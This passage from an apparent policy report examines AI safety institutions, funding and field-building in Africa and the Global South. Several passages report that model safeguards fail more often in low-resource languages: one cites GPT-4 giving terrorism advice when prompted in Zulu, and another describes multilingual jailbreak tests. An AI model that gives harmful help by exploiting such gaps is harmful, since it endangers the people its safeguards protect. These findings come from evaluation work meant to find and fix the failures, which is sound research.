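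IDRC's *Lab for the Ethics, Policy and Scaling of Responsible AI (LEPSAI)* lists a grant for one such centre, a laboratory in Kenya, of just under 2 million Canadian dollars over four years, or roughly US$350,000 a year. That is about ten times what BAISH budgeted for one full-time organiser, and the funding lasts eight times as long as BAISH's six-month grant.

AI4D's total funding is about US$17 million a year, and most of it does not go to AI safety. The thirteen philanthropic funders on Manifund's list expected to give more than a hundred times that total in 2026. But a university in Dakar or Kumasi may have a better chance of getting money from an aid agency that already works in its country than from a funder in San Francisco.

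Britain is cutting its annual aid spending by £6.5 billion between 2023 and 2027-28, according to *UK aid spending set to fall by around 42%* from ICAI, the country's aid watchdog. Eleven long-standing partners, including Kenya, Tanzania, Rwanda and Malawi, will each receive around £5 million a year by 2028-29. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, finds that direct British support for Africa has fallen by more than half, to its lowest level in 25 years.

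AI4D's funding may be safe until 2029. In *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, the aid commentator Vota (2026) found a single line for technology in the ministry's published allocations, worth £70 million over three years. He could not confirm that AI4D's money comes from that line. If it does, the programme could use about half of it, leaving little for anything new. The hub's three-year plan ends in late 2028 and AI4D ends six months later, so both will probably need new funding while the aid budget is near its lowest point.

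Donors can disappear quickly. USAID, the American aid agency, had agreed to help pay for one of AI4D's computing projects before the US government restructured it, and the British review mentions USAID's involvement in the programme's group of funders only in the past tense.

Centres can look for other income, but this may create conflicts of interest. The Global Center on AI Governance has worked with Google on a cloud policy paper and training for data protection authorities, and with Meta on how countries could align their AI rules. Both companies develop models that an African safety institute would want to test. The Center also works with the Gates Foundation and several universities, so it doesn't rely on the companies alone.

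Public universities and ministries usually pay according to fixed scales, so they cannot easily raise one salary to keep a specialist whom a foreign company wants to hire. A foreign grant can top up the salary, but only until the grant ends. A permanent post may therefore remove the insecurity that drives organisers out of volunteer groups, but specialists may still emigrate.

### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

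Countries without a government institute may still have independent organisations that see how people use AI. For this reason, fifteen organisations formed the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which they launched at India's AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026. The founding partners are Digital Futures Lab, the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil, and the International Innovation Corps.

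At the launch, Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab said that many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have their own safety institute soon. She argued that civil society organisations could find risks that laboratory tests miss because they work close to the people affected. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records her list of five projects for the first year:

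- tests of how well models work in several languages
- a classification of the harms AI does to women, for use in a database of incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, applied first to effects on jobs
- an assessment of AI tools for doctors and other health workers

The guidance for buyers could matter even in a country that develops no models. A health ministry that buys a chatbot for its clinics can require the seller to test it in local languages first, without any new law. The ministry would still need someone with the expertise to judge whether the test was good enough.

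Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what such a test should catch. When a pregnant woman's waters break, she may need urgent care, but some local languages describe this with a phrase that literally means "thrown away water". A model that understands only the literal words could miss the emergency. A translator who had never worked in a maternity ward might leave the phrase out of the test.

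The number of languages makes this work hard to expand. Chenai Chair said Masakhane's African languages centre was working on 50 of the continent's more than 2,000 languages. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how evaluators could keep up careful work with communities across thousands of languages when a single round of testing soon goes out of date as models change.

The network's members may get some of the data they need from developers. Abhishek Singh, who leads the Indian government's AI programme, said leading companies had promised at the summit to share data on how people use their models and to work on tests in more languages. This falls short of access to unreleased models, and the network cannot enforce the promise.

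By May 2026 the network had announced a *Global South AI Safety Report* on how people build and use AI systems in these regions, but the first edition was not yet out, according to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32*. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras had warned at the launch that several safety networks were starting at once, including others in Africa and China. He wanted them to divide up the work instead of competing. The same few experts are likely to sit on several of these networks, so each new one takes up some of their time.

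### How an African plan measured national activity

The most detailed African proposal for permanent institutions is *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, which Samuel Segun of the Global Center on AI Governance and 24 co-authors published in 2025. They found that only 26.8% of the African states measured had shown concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which assessed 138 countries on three kinds of evidence: government frameworks such as strategies, government actions, and initiatives by organisations outside government. A country qualified if it had at least one. Of the 41 African countries assessed, 11 qualified, and only Kenya had all three.

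This standard is easy to meet. Part of the evidence for Kenya is a passage in a digital plan that calls for a future AI strategy to make systems safe. A country could also qualify through the work of a university or charity, even if its government had done nothing. But the data cover only November 2021 to November 2023, so they leave out South Africa's draft AI policy of 2024 and the African Union's strategy. The figure is best read as a rough picture of 2023.

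The second edition of the index was due in July 2026, with evidence from more than 150 researchers. It will need careful reading because AI4D funds the index, helps governments write the strategies that count towards their scores, and judges its own success by how many scores improve. A country's score could rise because an AI4D researcher helped draft a good document, even if no one acts on it.

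The African agenda proposes five measures, and some have moved since 2025.

| Proposal | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Base AI safety policy on human rights, especially those of the most vulnerable | The Cape Town hub's register of harms to women follows this approach, but it is research and not law |
| Set up an African AI safety institute | The hub does some of the proposed research and training, without a government's authority |
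| Teach the public about AI | The Global Center on AI Governance opened a free online course, and more than 1,000 people registered |
| Build an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages | The hub has promised detection tools in several languages, and the Global South Network is working on tests |
| Hold an annual African Union forum on AI safety, with a mandate of at least ten years | The African Union's strategy had already called for a yearly conference, but no permanent forum appears to exist |

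The second proposal has progressed furthest, probably because the people who wanted it could carry it out themselves. Adams and Shock, who lead the hub, are both among the 25 authors. A university cannot set up a forum for all 55 members of the African Union without the agreement of their governments.

More people registered for the online course than the 200 the organisers had planned for, which shows strong demand. But registrations do not show what participants gained, and the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* found limited evidence on what skills training achieves. The need is large, since around two-thirds of the 3,095 South Africans in the Center's survey had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means. A course for the general public will not produce many safety researchers, but it may help voters and officials understand why a country should employ them.

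### Government institutes in Kenya, India and Brazil

A government safety institute can get information that no university would receive. Wiaterek and colleagues argue that countries outside the international network of these institutes risk missing intelligence that others will not volunteer about dangerous AI systems.

Kenya belongs to this network but had no dedicated institute in 2025. Its representative, special envoy on technology Philip Thigo, said at the February 2026 summit that Kenya was the network's only member from the Global South. An envoy can bring back useful information, but Kenya still needs people locally to test models and advise ministries on the results.

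*Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, a study from the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, compares existing and planned institutes in eleven jurisdictions, including India, Brazil and Kenya. By Thigo's account, neither India nor Brazil belonged to the network. Appearing in the study does not mean that an institute has a laboratory or even a full staff, because the study describes countries in the Global South as still setting theirs up. Staff numbers and budgets, which would show how much testing these institutes can do, are harder to find than announcements.

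Singh said that a few institutions in India had the necessary expertise, though it was limited, and he named the centre at IIT Madras. Mohanty says in *AI Governance In South Asia* that the centre does technical and policy research. A government that works through such centres can start faster than one that recruits a new team, but it has to share the researchers with their students and other funders.

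The Delhi researchers, whose study had support from the German foundation Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, doubt that countries in the Global South can simply copy the British or American model, because these countries have less money and face local problems such as low digital literacy. The researchers recommend giving people outside government a role in running the institutes, and choosing carefully where to spend money and technical effort. For a very small institute, this probably means doing one or two things well, such as testing models in the national languages, and relying on larger institutes for the rest.

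In 2025, Wiaterek and colleagues proposed pooling the effort across Africa through the Africa AI Council, a new body set up by Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries. The council would first assemble a temporary group of African experts to agree on a regional position and represent the continent abroad. It would then create a permanent task force to check whether AI systems in use meet safety standards and to give governments research on local risks. The task force could build on the ILINA Program in Kenya and the Wits MIND Institute in Johannesburg. As countries built their own teams, it would become a place for them to share what they learned.

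The main argument for a regional team is speed, because plans for national AI governance often take a year or two, and sometimes longer. A regional team would also cost less. Forty national centres with LEPSAI's budget would cost about US$14 million a year, nearly as much as AI4D spends in total. One regional team with a tenth of that sum could afford several senior researchers because it would not have to pay forty directors.

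A regional team would still need governments to cooperate. When the proposal came out, the council had published little about its plans, and Wiaterek and colleagues expected it to focus on economic growth and avoid heavy regulation. Such a council could easily host a group of advisers, but it would find it harder to give a task force the right to inspect a system that a member government had just bought.

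### Why these institutions concentrate on present harms

None of these institutions works mainly on alignment. A heading in the African agenda mentions loss of control, but the text beneath it is about armed drones, mercenaries and extremist groups, not AI systems that resist correction. The Global South Network's first projects concern languages, women's safety, government purchasing, jobs and health.

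The institutions' leaders say they are filling a gap. At the hub's launch, Shock called existential risks important but said that AI's effects on peace and security in African societies had been studied far less. He wanted urgent research on election disinformation, surveillance and effects on jobs, according to *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (Julius, 2025). Segun and colleagues fear that if powerful countries treat safety as purely technical, they will overlook the social and economic harms to which African countries are most exposed.

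Some of these harms have already begun. OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments aimed at influencing Ghana's presidential election. A researcher in Accra can study a case like this with public records and interviews, and explain it to an electoral commission. Field-builders disagree about whether such risks should take priority over more extreme ones, but an African ministry would understandably ask about them first.

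Funding goals and limited computing power also make it harder for African groups to study the most advanced models. AI4D exists to promote development, and the British ministry worked with IDRC to set targets for including women and disabled people. An applicant who proposed to study deception in advanced models would have to explain how the work would help meet those targets. Segun and colleagues also note that African groups lack the computing power to run complex automated tests on the most capable models. Such tests are a core part of the work at many government institutes. They want an African institute to secure that computing power, but they expect it to test locally developed models as well.

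The two agendas overlap most in language. Wiaterek and colleagues cite evidence that people can get around a model's safeguards more easily in languages with little training data, and that GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu. Tests for such failures are therefore useful to developers as well as to Zulu speakers. Shock similarly thinks tools built in Africa may prove more robust elsewhere because they have to handle more varied data.

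The overlap is much smaller for other projects. A register of harms to women can guide a regulator, but compiling it does not teach anyone to run an interpretability experiment or judge whether a training method makes a model more honest. Most of the new posts will therefore suit graduates in law, policy and social science, and people who can test models in African and Indian languages. A graduate of WhiteBox's interpretability course would still have to go abroad or work remotely to continue in that field.

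## Arguments for spreading the work and for concentrating it

Some people in the field think it is reasonable that graduates of local technical courses have to go abroad or work remotely, because a small field with few experienced researchers should gather its best recruits in one or two places. Others think this arrangement wastes capable people and leaves some failures of AI systems unnoticed.

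### Proximity, supervisors and time

Chance meetings have started several careers in AI safety. Max Nadeau planned to spend three days at a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area but stayed six weeks, because someone he met there offered him a teaching post at a machine-learning bootcamp. Redwood Research, the research organisation that ran the bootcamp, later took him on as an intern, and he went on to a job at Coefficient Giving. Adam Kaufman partly credits his job at Redwood to talking with its chief executive in a hot tub at a student retreat. Both stories come from *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a member of the Coefficient team that funds training and community-building. The author chose them to make a case, so we can learn little from them about how often such trips lead nowhere. But an online course is unlikely to produce many meetings like these.

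Former MATS fellows also value the people they met. In a survey analysed in *Where do MATS alumni go?*, 32 respondents said the programme had improved their research skills, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a mentor's reference. A remote programme can teach skills and provide a reference, but it offers fewer chances to meet anyone besides the mentor.

The shortage of supervisors is a stronger reason to concentrate the work. In a discussion below *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), the audit of 17 talent programmes, Ryan Kidd of MATS describes mentors, not fellows, as its main client. Mentors are unpaid and choose their own fellows, and the best want to work only with the most promising applicants. Kidd thinks strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows. If so, finding another hundred good applicants in Lagos would add few researchers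 in the short run, because they would compete for places that good applicants already fill. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

Most of the leading developers are also in a few cities. A safety method does little good until developers use it, and a researcher who knows their staff is more likely to learn what they need and persuade them to try something new.

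Training may also come too late to be useful. One commenter on the Coefficient article expected AI to surpass top human experts in about 2028. They guessed that half of the people who start serious safety work in the next year will never catch up with AI systems' research ability. They would already give introductory training a lower priority. A student who takes a 14-week course from January 2027 and a three-month fellowship that autumn would be looking for a first job in early 2028. A university centre that begins by training doctoral students would take years longer.

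The article's author replied that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. Another commenter thought people in the field achieve far less through research than by helping others understand the risks. One participant conceded that the argument about time applies much less to policy and communication. It is therefore a better argument against new alignment courses than against the governance posts that African institutions are creating.

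### How local programmes could fail or do harm

A field-builder who worked on Brazil's Condor Camp described several other risks in 2023. One was that the most talented people would probably find international opportunities without a local programme.

Training people in AI safety can also help make AI more powerful instead of safer. The field-builder had met people from low- and middle-income countries who found the arguments for AI safety convincing, went abroad for fellowships, and ended up doing research on AI capabilities at leading companies. These are anecdotes, and the two kinds of work overlap, since interpretability research can contribute to both. The risk is probably at least as great in San Francisco, where many of those companies recruit.

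Amateurish outreach can discredit the subject in a country where few people have heard of it. An official who has a frustrating meeting with an unprepared group can turn to one of the many other organisations that want to talk about AI, and may never come back. The field-builder advised newcomers to start small, for instance by training a few colleagues, to ask experienced people for criticism early, and to approach senior officials only once they had a good record.

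This advice doesn't require the work to stay in California. The field-builder also saw a case for moving faster, while the public was interested and before other groups had set the terms of the debate. Coefficient's author accepts that programmes can misrepresent important ideas or empower people who later do damage, but thinks the benefits so far have substantially outweighed the harm. The author has also found that events and training programmes can have a sizeable effect without being exceptionally good. This is encouraging for small groups, provided they don't make their early mistakes while working with ministers.

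### Untried talent

Searching more widely is most useful if the people who select candidates often misjudge them. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated the promise of 60 junior researchers on a ten-point scale and later rerated them. The average barely changed, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. If the changes followed a bell curve, nearly half of the ratings moved by a point or more. The two strongest performers had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

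A fellowship that admits one applicant in a hundred is likely to turn away some excellent people, but this doesn't show that they are in Accra rather than Boston. The reason to recruit in Accra is that few people have recruited there before. The first recruitment event in a new city may reach many students who don't know about the field, while the tenth at Harvard will mostly reach students who already do.

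Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey provides some evidence in favour of local groups. Of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, 82 listed a university group among the four main influences on their careers, more than listed any other influence. But Coefficient funded many of these groups, and it found some of its respondents through organisations that do this kind of work. The groups in the survey report's success stories were mostly at universities such as Harvard, Oxford and Cambridge. A group without experienced researchers nearby may do less well.

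Kidd's own career depended on both a local group and a main centre. He was studying for a doctorate in physics at the University of Queensland, and he ranks the effective altruism group there as his most important influence. A workshop in Berkeley then introduced him to leading researchers and funders. Most students in Lagos or Dhaka would find that trip much harder to arrange than an Australian would.

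Lower costs are a smaller advantage, because groups in cheaper countries save on organisers' pay but not on remote teachers or rented chips.

### Safeguards in other languages

The clearest technical reason to spread the work is that safeguards developed mainly in English can fail in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of a joint test of this by government bodies from eight countries and the European Union. The test covered ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay, and two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts concerned privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Human reviewers judged whether each answer was acceptable.

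On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Most other languages scored slightly below English, but all were within roughly 10% to 15% of it. Results were worst on jailbreaks, where at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, both models did better in some other languages than in English.

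Safeguards are therefore also weak in the languages of some richer countries. Japan and South Korea have plenty of AI researchers who can test models in their own languages, but few people are paid to do this in Kiswahili. The two models' results in Kiswahili also differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories.

The exercise also showed why people who speak the language have to check the answers. A third model rated the same answers, and its ratings differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. Some Telugu answers were gibberish, and an evaluator who couldn't read Telugu might count them as safe.

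These results are only indicative. Vij and colleagues used one run per language, had few reviewers for most languages, and tested two models from 2024. Some translated prompts also made little sense outside their original culture.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) covers 23 languages and examines why models refused fewer harmful requests in those with less training data. The models continued to answer harmless requests in these languages. By examining the models' internal activity, the researchers could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Their measure scored above 0.85 in most languages, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The information that a request was harmful was therefore present inside the models but often did not lead to a refusal.

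This finding supports both spreading the work and concentrating it. Developers still need speakers of Hausa or Telugu to find such failures and check repairs. But if the fault is in the link between recognising harm and refusing, one team might be able to repair it for many languages at once, and that team would probably work for the developer.

### Local institutions and severe risks

Some failures depend more on a country's institutions than on its language. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) distinguishes model risks, such as deception or help with biological weapons, from deployment risks, which come from how people and institutions use a system. For example, a credit-scoring system can shut informal workers out of loans, and an automated welfare system can leave people with no way to appeal. A model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities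 and still cause such harm. Orembo, who sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, points out that many safety rules rely on working courts, strong data-protection authorities and a press that can expose failures.

Local knowledge can also help with more extreme misuse. On a panel recorded in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy discussed AI-assisted cybercrime in South-East Asia. Scam centres in countries such as Myanmar and Cambodia already involve hundreds of thousands of people and take billions of dollars from Americans. Kraprayoon wanted tests of AI models to reflect how these criminals work. A tester in London can measure whether a model writes a convincing message, but may not know which part of the operation the criminals most want to automate.

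The case for local work is weaker for alignment itself. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) considers whether African conditions could produce their own kinds of misalignment, and concludes that unfamiliar conditions there are more likely to expose faults that models have everywhere. That is a good reason to test models in African settings, but researchers could work on those faults from anywhere.

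### A voice in international rules

Governments that cannot test AI systems have to rely on evidence from elsewhere. Orembo reports that several complained about this in July 2026 at the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. A delegate from Pakistan said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister said that concentrating AI infrastructure in a few places also concentrates the evidence about its risks.

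Kenya's experience suggests that a few specialists can give a government a role. Kenya took part in the joint language test, and two of the contributors, Michael Michie and Stephanie Kasaon, also wrote the paper on African evaluations with Ireri. Kraprayoon argued that countries should not need an advanced laboratory to join such discussions. South-East Asian countries were considering a shared safety network because most could not staff their own institute.

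Expertise doesn't guarantee influence, though. Safety institutes get access to unreleased models through voluntary arrangements with companies, so a company could turn down a request from a team in Nairobi, however good the team was.

Local governments may not listen to their specialists either. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, rated the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 African countries as all strongly focused on development. They rated safety as highly prominent only in Nigeria's and Morocco's, and as having little prominence in six others. Discussion of risk was mostly about near-term problems such as disinformation, privacy and job losses, with very little about the concentration of power or the most advanced systems. The ratings are Iluobe and Selvan's own judgements of official documents, which may be a poor guide to what governments do. Still,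 they suggest that advocates of AI safety in many African countries will have to compete with enthusiasm for AI, whichever risks they care about most.

### The dispute over what counts as safety

Critics say the field's agenda reflects the concerns of rich countries. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, argues that the field pays too much attention to speculative threats to human existence and too little to harm that people already suffer. Institutions in high-income countries set the field's priorities, and widely used tests of AI models rely heavily on knowledge of American law, politics and culture. At a webinar in September 2025, Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa, a policy institute, objected on moral grounds that safety without justice protects only some people.

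Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori graduate student in Australia, made the most severe criticism at the Brookings panel. He said the AI safety movement had failed and become "a form of technological theology", preparing for systems that did not yet exist while data centres used water and power in a region where the sea was rising.

Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation told the panel that "AI safety" had no clear definition in Latin America and perhaps no perfect Spanish translation. Debate there centred on bias, transparency, privacy and human oversight. Most of the AI systems in use came from abroad, but few bills specified what their developers would be required to do. Levy Daniel considered Brazil's bill an exception because it set out a detailed method for assessing a system's effects.

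Other researchers from these regions put catastrophic risk first. Condor Camp was set up to find Brazilian students who could work on threats to humanity's survival. Wiaterek and colleagues warn that advanced AI could cause mass deaths or even human extinction long before Africa sees the promised benefits. At the same webinar as Timcke, Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI described an experiment in which an AI agent without safeguards designed toxic substances. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* reports his conclusion that governments should not wait for an attack, because by then it might be too late. A toxin would be as dangerous in Accra as in Boston, and a country with weaker hospitals would have more trouble coping.

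Ireri and colleagues also focus on severe harm, but they define it to suit smaller economies, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or damage worth 5% of a country's GDP. OpenAI and Anthropic use a similar number of casualties, but their financial threshold is hundreds of billions of dollars, more than most African countries produce in a year. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid could therefore ruin a country without reaching the companies' financial threshold.

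Some of the same people argue for both kinds of work. Okolo co-wrote both the warning about extinction and the paper on severe African risks. Jonathan Shock, who wanted Cape Town's hub to study elections and jobs, also co-wrote that paper. Iluobe and Selvan see the two agendas as complementary, because disinformation today can weaken the democratic oversight a country will need when AI becomes more powerful. An organiser in Nigeria similarly argues that weak regulators can themselves lead to catastrophe, because people could gradually lose control of important decisions without noticing.

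The critics' description also fits the field's public debates better than its published research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers and found that only 28, or 1.3%, addressed catastrophic risk. About 11% mentioned harm to people, and none named Black communities. Most of the abstracts described what a model did, such as producing a harmful answer, without saying who would suffer. Researchers may study interpretability because they fear a catastrophe without saying so in the abstract, so the 1.3% figure probably understates how many of the papers were motivated by catastrophic risk.

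The disagreement is hardest to avoid when a group can pay only one or two people. Someone who thinks AI could kill millions within a few years will want them to work on preventing that, while someone who thinks the risk is remote will point out that nobody else in the country is checking the credit-scoring system.

### What an added researcher costs

A simple model can show how far the choice between cheap local courses and expensive fellowships depends on unknowns:

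**cost per added researcher = total cost ÷ (participants × share who enter the field × share of those entrants who would not have entered otherwise)**

The examples below compare a local part-time course with a fellowship in a main centre.

| | Local course | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 100 |
| Total cost | $21,000 | $5 million |
| Share who enter the field | 10% | 80% |
| Share of entrants who would not have entered otherwise | 50% | 25% |
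| Added researchers | 1 | 20 |
| Cost per added researcher | $21,000 | $250,000 |

The course's budget is $12,000 in direct costs, similar to TARA's, plus $9,000 for three months of an organiser's time at BAISH's rate. The figure of 10% entering the field is a guess between BAISH's record of about 6% at most and the 29% of TARA graduates who had found roles after six months.

The fellowship resembles MATS. The assumed total of $50,000 per fellow is meant to cover the stipend and compute budget ($27,000 in summer 2026), housing, meals, travel and a research manager. MATS says about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security.

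The 25% is little more than a guess, but there is reason to think the share is fairly low. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 24% of fellows, when asked what they might have done without the programme, mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor. People willing to do that unpaid and alone might well have entered the field eventually.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the resulting cost per added researcher.

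| Assumption changed | Local course | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $12,000 to $30,000 (same range for the total) | $200,000 to $350,000 (total of $4 million to $7 million) |
| Share who enter | $70,000 to $7,000 (3% to 30%) | $400,000 to $222,000 (50% to 90%) |
| Share who would not have entered otherwise | $52,500 to $13,100 (20% to 80%) | $625,000 to $125,000 (10% to 50%) |

The result for the course depends most on the share of graduates who enter the field, which can change it tenfold. An organiser could measure this share by contacting every graduate after a year. For the fellowship, the biggest unknown is how many entrants would have joined the field without it, which changes the result fivefold. Measuring that would require comparing fellows with rejected applicants, and programmes have not yet published such comparisons.

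The course could cost more per added researcher than a fellowship. If only 3% of course participants entered the field and 80% of those would have done so anyway, each added researcher would cost $175,000. If 90% of fellows entered the field and 50% of those would have done so anyway, each would cost about $111,000.

A cheaper fellowship elsewhere could also compete. At Cape Town's $20,500 per place, the fellowship's original shares of 80% and 25% would give a cost of $102,500. Cape Town could match the $250,000 of the main-centre example even with much weaker results, for instance if 41% of its fellows entered the field and only a fifth of those did so because of the fellowship.

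Arb Research, a consultancy, estimated in 2024 that AI Safety Camp cost $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. The course's figure of $21,000 is in the middle of that range, but this does not confirm the guesses behind the figure. Arb also warned that the camp attracted people who were already interested in AI safety and might not have needed it. Its estimate also covers earlier years, when fewer people were probably competing for each post.

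The formula also leaves out the value of bringing people into the field sooner, which Kidd describes as the main goal of MATS. Even if all 80 of the fellowship's entrants would have joined the field eventually, getting each of them started a year earlier would add 80 years of research for $5 million, or $62,500 per year of research. A full year is probably optimistic, since only 10% of alumni in an earlier MATS survey said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months.

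The formula also treats all researchers as equally valuable. An organiser at the training camp ML4Good thought that the three best participants in a group of 15 often had more effect than the other 12 combined. If so, a local course might have poor average results for several years and still be worth its cost because of one graduate.

The most important omission for low-resource settings is the cost of the next step after the course. A course graduate who takes an existing fellowship place may only displace an equally good applicant. If a funder pays for an extra $50,000 place, the cost of the added researcher rises from $21,000 to $71,000, and someone still has to find another supervisor.
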